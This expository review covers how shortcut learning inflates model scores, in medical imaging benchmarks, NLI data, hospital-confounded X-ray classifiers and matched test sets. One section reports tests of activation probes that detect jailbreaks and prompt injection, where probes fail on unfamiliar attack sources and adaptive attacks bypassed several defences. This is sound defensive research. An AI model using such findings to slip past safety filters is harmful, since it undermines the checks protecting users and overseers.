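On the full set, the models kept 86% of their score without the image. Random guessing would give about 22%, so the options alone added several points. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to guess from the options, using details such as their length and the name of the dataset. It scored 38.1% on about half the questions. Prompting a finished model may therefore understate how much the options reveal about the answers.

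To test whether models used particular clues, the researchers edited the options without changing the medical content. In 306 questions the correct option was the longest, so they had GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong ones. In 101 others, only the correct option had a certain kind of wording about place, direction or source. In another 101, words such as "always" or "only" made a wrong option easy to dismiss. Seventeen model configurations answered each original and edited question 20 times.

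| Clue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points | −7.60 to −5.59 |
| Telltale wording about place or source | 101 | −4.77 points | −5.86 to −3.70 |
| Absolute wording in wrong options | 101 | −3.50 points | −5.18 to −1.79 |

Lengthening a wrong answer might also make it more convincing, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. Wang and colleagues therefore shortened the correct option instead and left the others unchanged. With only the options visible, models chose the correct one 6.79 percentage points less often. In 21 cases where the edit left the text unchanged, the difference was 0.27 percentage points, well within chance. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions, found none invalid, and had minor concerns about eight. The researchers still acknowledge that changes in plausibility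 may have contributed.

Removing clues affected some models much more than others. Without the length clue, GPT-5.4's score fell by only 1.8 points, which could be chance, while a small Qwen model's fell by 10.7. When Wang and colleagues erased visual clues such as arrows and circles from 200 images, GPT-5.4 lost almost nothing and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini lost 3.55 points. Neutralising background details such as a patient's occupation in 302 questions changed each model family's average by little more than a point at most.

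These edits show that models respond to the clues, but they explain little of the 54.0%. The 306 questions with the length clue are 4% of the total, so a loss of 6.58 points on them would lower the overall score by only about a quarter of a point. Much of the rest may come from legitimate evidence, such as a patient's age, symptoms and history, which a doctor would also use to make a diagnosis. For this reason, Wang and colleagues decide question by question whether a clue counts as a shortcut. The 54.0% is therefore not a measure of cheating, though it does mean that the 62.6% can't be taken as a measure of how well the models read images.

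For the filtered subset, Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 of 4,432 candidate questions, partly for difficulty and for dependence on the image, and repaired or dropped those with known clues. Without the image, accuracy fell to 5.2%. Random guessing would get at least 20% on questions with five or fewer options, so the low accuracy is probably due largely to selecting questions that models had already failed.

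Selecting difficult questions also tends to select broken ones. Medical experts classified 70 wrong answers on material from the subset and attributed 29 to a fault in the question or its data, more than to any other cause. The models did slightly better without the question text than with it, and the experts found no single reason for this. Wang and colleagues call the subset "shortcut-mitigated, not shortcut-free".

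Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found much the same with commercial models in *Mirage* (2026). They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, with the medical benchmarks at the high end. The models often described the missing image in detail, and their explanations read just like those they gave when they had the image.

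Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they left the image out without telling it. Many developers use the explicit request to find questions that need no image, so they probably miss some. The researchers suspect that the model draws on more hidden patterns when it proceeds as if an image were there, but they did not examine its internals.

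The researchers also trained a small text-only model on about 573,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a held-out test from the same dataset, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had learned patterns in how the dataset's questions and answers are written, not how to read X-rays, since it never received one.

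Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. But not all the deleted questions were faulty. On questions with five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so this rule would discard about half of a benchmark with no faulty questions. The researchers treat the cleaned scores as a way to compare those particular models, not as absolute measures.

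### An available shortcut may go unused

A high partial-input score proves that the data contains a shortcut, but not that a model trained on the full input uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether such a model does in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a language model, on SNLI hypotheses alone and another on both sentences. The first scored 70% and the second 91%. Because their accuracy differed by 21 percentage points, the two models must have given different answers on at least 21% of the test.

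The researchers then picked items that a simple model had got right, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one item, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walked the ox through a green field, contradicted this, so the researchers replaced it with one in which the ox carried her across the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before and be wrong.

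On 300 such SNLI items, the full model was right about 73% of the time. It did best (90%) when a contradiction became an entailment and worst (42%) when a neutral pair became one. So the model was plainly using the premise, but the title's "they don't" overstates the case. Accuracy was well below 91%, and Srikanth and Rudinger write that the model overcame the artifacts in many cases but not all. They recommend treating a strong partial-input baseline as a warning sign. A later paper, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that full-input models may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

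Even tests on the finished model can give conflicting results about how much it uses an image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared two versions of a medical model, one further trained on text alone and the other on images with text. Both scored 63% on 100 radiology questions. With a blank grey image, the text-trained version fell to 51% and the image-trained one to 44%, which suggests that the image-trained version depended more on the image. But when the researchers substituted another image from the same dataset, the image-trained version changed only 29% of its answers, compared with 42% for the text-trained one, which suggests the opposite. With only 100 questions, some of these differences may be chance.

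### Clues that need the whole input

A low partial-input score does not show that the data are clean. Feng and colleagues built datasets with flaws that a partial-input baseline could not detect. In one, they made three copies of every SNLI hypothesis, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypothesis can do no better than chance, because every hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model that also sees the premise can score 100% by reading the label there.

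Testing the premise alone would expose that trick, so they designed another that survives both tests. They put one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis, and let the combination determine the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
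| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. The two together always determine it, so a model that sees the full input could score 100% without understanding any of the sentences.

Real data contain milder versions. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. One of those items paired the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with the single word "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training captions.

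Word overlap is another clue that a hypothesis-only model can't detect, because detecting it requires both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Finding out whether a model relies on overlap requires a test such as HANS, which uses sentence pairs written to make overlap misleading.

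## Tests on hospitals and datasets left out of training

Hiding part of the input can only expose clues in the part that remains. A tester can instead use whole inputs from a new source, which medical researchers call external validation. If a model relies on a particular hospital's mark, it should do worse on X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

Scores usually fall when models are tested on hospitals or datasets left out of training. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a systematic review in which 80% of algorithms did worse on outside data and 24% did worse by more than 10%. A fall can have several causes, so the most useful studies also include experiments that help identify the cause.

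### Pneumonia at a third hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share that showed signs of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and used Indiana only for testing. No NIH or Mount Sinai patient had images in both the training and test sets. The table gives each network's AUC:

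| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but no more than 0.805 on either hospital's patients alone. AUC measures how often a network ranks a patient with the disease above one without it. Most of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai and most of the other patients were at NIH, so nearly three-quarters of the pairs match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. A network that recognises the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without using any information from the lungs.

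Zech and colleagues ranked patients using only the pneumonia rate at their hospital, ignoring the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. The published figures imply that the network ranked about 98% of pairs of patients from different hospitals correctly, compared with 73% to 81% of pairs from the same hospital. Training on both hospitals hardly changed its ability to rank patients within either one.

At Indiana, the same network's AUC was 0.815. With the threshold set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% at Indiana. It still had a higher AUC there than either network trained on a single hospital's data, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error overlap. The pooled-test AUC of 0.931 was therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere, but these results don't show that pooling the data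 produced a worse model.

The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture, but cropping it out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

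Training and testing at a single hospital doesn't necessarily remove the confounder either. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly classified all 6,254 test images as coming from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

### The same hospitals with different rates of illness

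A network that can recognise a hospital may not use that ability to diagnose pneumonia. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two training hospitals. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals differed. They then trained a new network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC at Indiana |
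|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both training hospitals, the networks did about as well at Indiana as on the pooled test. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew, the pooled score rose and the Indiana score tended to fall. The training hospitals, the number of patients and the network design stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the networks were using the difference in rates.

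The hospital that supplied most of the cases also changed. Mount Sinai's labels were looser, because an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. But the pooled score also rose when nearly all the cases came from NIH, so loose labels can't fully explain the increase.

The evidence that unequal rates hurt performance at Indiana is weaker than the evidence that they inflated the pooled score. Indiana had only 39 cases, so each figure there has a margin of roughly 0.08 to 0.1 either way, and even the intervals around 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. However, all four networks trained on unequal rates did worse there than the one trained on equal rates.

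### When every positive comes from one source

Mount Sinai and NIH each had some patients with pneumonia and some without, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their positive X-rays from one collection and all their negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal publication 2021).

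The researchers recreated the usual kind of dataset by combining 408 positive images, mostly from websites and figures in scientific papers, with negative images from NIH. They built a second dataset from two collections in the Valencia region of Spain, one positive and one negative. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-back images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. The researchers had expected less confounding in the Spanish data, yet networks trained on it also did well on images from the same dataset and poorly on images from outside it. The Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region, but the confounder remained because they came from different collections, made at different times.

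DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the fall. Simpler models, which might have picked up fewer shortcuts, had the same gap. The labels also differed in meaning. Images in publications tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

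They then looked for the shortcuts themselves. A saliency map shows how much each pixel influenced a prediction. Their method gradually blends a reference image into the X-ray and tracks how the network's output responds to each pixel along the way. The influence of pixel i is

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

where x is the X-ray, x′ is a random negative image from the training data, α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend, and f is the network's output. A pixel gets a high value if it differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it.

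Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the markers that label the patient's left or right side.

The researchers also trained a pair of image-generating networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. Two other networks were used to assess whether the results looked like real X-rays from the other class. To discourage needless changes, training penalized differences between the original image and the result of converting it and then converting it back. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease would, but they also changed side markers and image edges. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the converted images to the opposite class. This shows that the conversions changed features the classifiers used, but not how much each feature mattered.

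Saliency maps can mislead, so DeGrave and colleagues checked individual features by editing images. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, which divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only about four did on the negative one. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits show that the networks responded to irrelevant features, but a few images aren't enough to measure how much of the overall score came from them.

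Perfect confounding also rules out a common fix, training a model to ignore anything that reveals an image's source. If the source and the diagnosis always coincide, a model that can't tell the sources apart can't tell the diagnoses apart either. Janizek explains in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that such techniques can help only when the association is weaker. A better fix is for each institution in a study to supply both positive and negative images, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

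### Harmful prompts from 18 datasets

Collections of prompts often have the same defect. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that used the same password-guarding task. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. On the 11 datasets with only one kind of prompt, a probe could classify prompts correctly just by recognising their source, for example by learning that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless.

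Fomin tested for this with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), which trains a probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The probes read the activations of four language models:

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC under LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
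| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the share of pairs in which a harmless prompt ranked above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Cross-validation also gave almost no sign that probes on the Qwen models would do so much worse than probes on the other models.

Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama probe's accuracy with and without training data from the same source:

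| Dataset | Same source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and hijacked instructions) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (overridden instructions and political bias) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

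Single-class datasets can't explain all of this, since four of the six contain both kinds of prompt. Other results varied even more. When tested on datasets left out of its training, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, a dataset of the same general type. On InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, it caught 98.9%, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

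Some of the fall in the pooled AUC may come from LODO combining scores from 17 separately trained probes into one ranking. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, and a probe could rank the prompts within a new dataset well but give them all scores that are too low. That would still be a real failure for a filter with one fixed threshold.

### Looking for the features responsible

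Fomin then trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. As with the network that recognised hospitals, this result shows that a shortcut was available, but not that the safety probe used it.

To look for shortcuts in the probe, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept that a person can interpret. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin's retention measure records how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing from training:

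rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. The minimum selects the dataset whose removal weakens the feature most. If a feature's weight falls from 2 in the full probe to 0.06 without that dataset, its retention is 0.03, so nearly all of its apparent usefulness came from that dataset. A negative retention means the feature switched from indicating an attack to indicating harmlessness, or the reverse.

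Fomin classified 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. That cutoff is arbitrary. With a cutoff of 0.3, 14% of the 50 features would count as shortcuts instead of 28%, and with a cutoff of 0.7, 56% would. Six of the 14 were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so they would have looked like genuine signs of an attack in a simple comparison of the two classes.

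Removing the shortcut features lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap, and suggests that other features carry the same information and replace them once they are removed. The retention measure can identify unstable features, but the experiment gives no evidence that deleting them improves the filter.

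Fomin also tried seven repairs, six on Llama and one on Gemma. None came close to closing the gap:

| Repair | Change in LODO accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Train against a second model that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
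| Give categories of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

The second repair, which removed directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry some information about attacks. This is a milder version of the problem in the COVID-19 data. When many sources contain only one class, it is hard to remove signs of the source without also removing signs of the target concept.

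### Shortcuts that travel

A hospital or dataset left out of training can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. In the NIH data, many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax already show the tube. A network that learned to look for tubes could pass a test at any hospital that treats the condition the same way. In an emergency department, it could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

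DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this in their own networks. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, almost as well on outside images as on familiar ones. If men are more often positive in both datasets, for example, a network can gain accuracy on both by recognising men. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, since half of it disappeared on outside images and some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that still worked there. They didn't measure how much of the rest came from shortcuts, so "minority" is a reasonable inference.

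A steady score across hospitals therefore doesn't establish that a model learned the right concept. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's own hospital system and 0.79 to 0.82 on three outside datasets. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on features specific to one hospital, but a model that had partly learned to recognise age or sex could get the same results. Ruling that out requires a different test, such as one that matches ill and healthy patients on those traits.

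The same could happen with prompts. A probe that detects blunt phrasing will pass LODO if the attacks in every public dataset are phrased bluntly. Only a test that changes the wording without changing the request would expose the problem.

### Scores that fall for other reasons

A model with the right concept can also do worse at a new hospital if the cases there are harder. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) checked for this by comparing models with radiologists on X-rays from both the training hospital and a new one. It took eight models trained on X-rays from Stanford and tested them on 420 from NIH. It scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing.

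For enlarged hearts, the models' average fell from 0.643 at Stanford to 0.517 at NIH. The radiologists' score also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492, which makes the models' drop weaker evidence of a shortcut. Across all five conditions, the models' average was 0.570 at Stanford and 0.578 at NIH, and none of the eight models did significantly worse than the radiologists at NIH. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest that larger and better training datasets may explain why their results were more encouraging than those of Zech and colleagues. Training only on images from one hospital may also have helped, because differences between hospitals could not then predict the diagnosis. The more recent *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports less reassuring results. Models trained on any one of four public X-ray collections did well on that collection and much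 worse on others.

A new dataset may also define the target concept differently, in which case a low score is weak evidence that a classifier learned a shortcut. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak classifier had an AUC of only 0.574 on 200 unfamiliar prompts, and treats such failures as evidence that models had memorised benchmarks. But the prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, without the role-play or other framing that a jailbreak classifier is supposed to detect. Fomin found a similar mismatch with ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector, which caught every attempt to extract a password and none of the plain harmful requests.

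A network can do poorly on unfamiliar images whichever part of the image it uses. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on X-rays with the lungs covered and tested them on outside datasets. The AUC of these networks was almost always close to 0.5, as one would expect if they depended on shortcuts specific to their training data. But networks trained on the lungs alone often fell close to 0.5 too. Those networks may have found shortcuts inside the lungs, or real signs of disease may have looked different in the new images, and we can't tell which from the outside scores.

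Changing the training can provide better evidence of why a model does worse on outside data. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, trained one network with a yes-or-no label for each X-ray and another with boxes drawn around the damage. For fractures, the first network had an AUC of 0.93 on its own test set, but 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside datasets. The network trained with boxes reached 0.67 and 0.78 on the same outside datasets. This suggests that some of the first network's drop came from relying on the wrong parts of the image. But the two networks also differed in design and image resolution, so the boxes may not explain all of the improvement.

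A model can score higher on external data than on internal data. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* describes a model whose AUC was 0.864 on internal data and 0.931 on external data, possibly because the disease progressed at different rates in the two groups of patients. If the external cases are easier, they could hide the drop in performance from losing a shortcut.

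### A few sources are a small sample

Fomin gives a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the Llama probe's LODO result. The interval is narrow because Fomin treats the 105,000 prompts as the sample. For a company predicting how a filter will do on an unfamiliar source, the relevant sample is the 17 datasets. The probe's accuracy on them averaged 80.6% and ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the margin of error on that average would be about eight points, and accuracy on one more dataset could plausibly fall between 45% and 100%.

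The datasets left out in these tests are not a random sample, and some resemble one another. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so when Fomin left out only one of them, the probe could still learn from the other. Average accuracy on the two was 71.1% with one left out at a time and 44.6% with both left out. Part of the drop may have occurred because training no longer included a whole type of attack. Either way, 71.1% is too optimistic an estimate for a filter that will face a type of request it has never seen.

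Medical studies often have even fewer sources. Zech and colleagues had one hospital outside all their training data, and DeGrave and colleagues had two datasets to test against each other. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found a similar fall in COVID-19 detection performance, but acknowledges that it had too few sources to tell whether the cause was the sources themselves, undisclosed image processing or something else.

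A left-out source also becomes a less reliable test once developers use it to make decisions. For the models other than Llama, Fomin reported results from the layer of activations with the best LODO accuracy. Choosing the layer this way tends to make the result look slightly better than it would on a dataset that played no part in the choice.

LODO also tests a filter on attacks written without knowledge of how that filter works, whereas real attackers can adapt to it. Fomin warns that a probe with a small gap between cross-validation and LODO may still be easy to evade, and cites Nasr and colleagues, who bypassed 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

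## Splitting and matching the test set

Testing a model on an outside source requires data from that source, but testers can also learn a lot from the test set they already have. They can score parts of it separately, or resample it so that a suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in the NIH X-rays. A radiologist noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and then recorded whether each positive test image showed one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

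Drains appeared in 80% of the positive test images. Those patients were already being treated, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on the people who least need the software. Detection matters more for untreated patients, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, where one label covers several distinct kinds of case and nobody has recorded which kind each case is.

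The 80% figure may be too high. If the researchers compared both groups with the same negative images, the overall AUC should be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted by group size. A share of 80% would give 0.91, while the reported 0.87 implies about 60%. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (*Slicing Through Bias*, 2024) used other annotations of NIH images and found drains in 49.5% of male and 42.8% of female patients with pneumothorax. At any of these shares, the overall AUC hides the difference between the two groups.

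A low score on a subgroup doesn't always indicate a shortcut. In the same paper, a hip-fracture network caught 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which are harder to see. Collapsed lungs without a drain could also be harder to see, perhaps because they are smaller. To tell whether a low score comes from a shortcut or from harder cases, a tester needs images in which the drain and the disease conflict.

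Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built such a test. They trained a network on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other patients did not. The AUC was 0.995 when they compared ill patients with drains to healthy patients without them, but 0.226 when they compared ill patients without drains to healthy patients with them. In the second comparison, the network ranked the healthy patient higher about 77% of the time. Difficult images alone would push the AUC towards 0.5, not far below it. The test had only 100 images, and another network supplied the drain labels, but neither is likely to explain such a large reversal.

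The network had still learned something about the disease. Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains, to cancel the difference in pneumothorax prevalence between the two groups. The AUC was then 0.73 on both comparisons.

### Matching fractures with similar patients

Splitting works well for one or two variables. With many variables, the groups soon become tiny, so matching is more practical. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. The researchers kept all 207 of the test set's fractures and chose a similar number of X-rays without fractures as controls. They first chose the controls at random. They then matched each fracture patient to the control with the most similar records,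 and repeated the matching using more of the records each time.

If both patients in a pair were imaged on the same scanner, recognising the scanner can't help a network rank them. The table combines the published AUCs with counts from Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint.

| How they chose the controls | AUC | Fractures caught | Controls wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 155 of 207 | 49 of 209 |
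| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 161 of 207 | 68 of 198 |
| Also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 155 of 207 | 95 of 209 |
| Also on hospital variables, such as scanner and department | 0.52 | 153 of 207 | 128 of 204 |

Every row uses the same fractures, and the network detected about as many each time. But it flagged more of the controls when their records were more like those of the fracture patients. On the fully matched set it did no better than guessing, with a 95% interval for the AUC of 0.46 to 0.58. Comparing the random sample with the full test set, where the AUC was 0.78, shows that shrinking the test set and balancing the classes had not lowered the score.

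A tester who had recorded only age and sex would have seen the AUC fall by 0.01 and passed the network. The hospital variables mattered most. A model that used them without any image predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve its predictions.

This network was weak, however. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, processed it with a network trained on everyday photographs, and summarised the result in ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. With so little detail, the classifier was unlikely to find a thin fracture line, so the finding shows only what this model relied on.

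### A fracture model that passed

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the procedure on a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. The network's AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls.

The two results show that matching can expose a model's dependence on confounders, and that it doesn't necessarily lower the score of a model that can detect the fracture. They don't show which difference between the two models explains the different outcomes. Gale's network trained on about eight times as many fractures, using images that were zoomed in on the hip joint and kept much more detail. The Adelaide records also contained fewer variables to match on, and those variables had weaker links to fractures. The steady 0.99 is therefore good evidence that the network didn't depend on the matched variables, but it doesn't rule out dependence on others.

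Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, later examined the Adelaide network more closely. On 200 fractures and 200 other hips, its AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, its AUC was 0.980. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, the network caught 95.5% of fractures in the Adelaide data and only 75.0% in the Stanford data, which the researchers considered clinically unusable. To catch more than 95% at Stanford, they had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which raised the false-positive rate from zero to about 12%. The AUC did not reveal this problem because it measures only how well the network ranks fractures above other hips, regardless of the threshold.

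The audit also split the Adelaide results by patient and by type of fracture, and found nothing alarming. A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors and noticed that abnormal bones were common among them. The test set contained six cases of Paget's disease or a badly deformed hip. The network got three of them wrong, or 50%, compared with 2.5% of cases overall. Three errors in six cases is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable and say the purpose of an audit is to discover possible failures. A developer would need to collect more of these cases to measure the rate.

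### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

In both the drain and the abnormal bone cases, a radiologist noticed a pattern. Slice discovery methods try to automate the search for such patterns. They convert each image into a list of numbers, usually taken from inside a network, cluster images with similar numbers, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. A person then examines the worst clusters to try to work out what their images have in common.

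Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases. Drains appeared in 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few, so the method could have led a reviewer to the drains. It failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where the clusters had nearly the same proportions of the subgroups the radiologist had already found.

Olesen and colleagues used a more elaborate version and found a shortcut they had not known about. Their network detected atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses air. Among images without the condition, cables from a heart monitor appeared in 95% of a sample from the worst cluster and 10% of a sample from the best. Among images with the condition, cables appeared in 50% of the sample from the worst cluster and 99% of the sample from the best. The network evidently did well when cables were present with the disease and absent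 without it, although this alone doesn't show that the cables caused its answers.

Olesen and colleagues also used matching to explain an earlier finding that pneumothorax networks performed differently on men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. Drains were more common in one sex than the other, and when the team equalised them in the test set, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

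Automatic searches for subgroups usually find larger performance differences than splitting by recorded variables does. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, divided 22,281 test X-rays into 15 clusters and measured how well a network detected enlarged hearts in each. Recall ranged from 10% to 98% across the clusters, and from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded variables such as age, sex and race.

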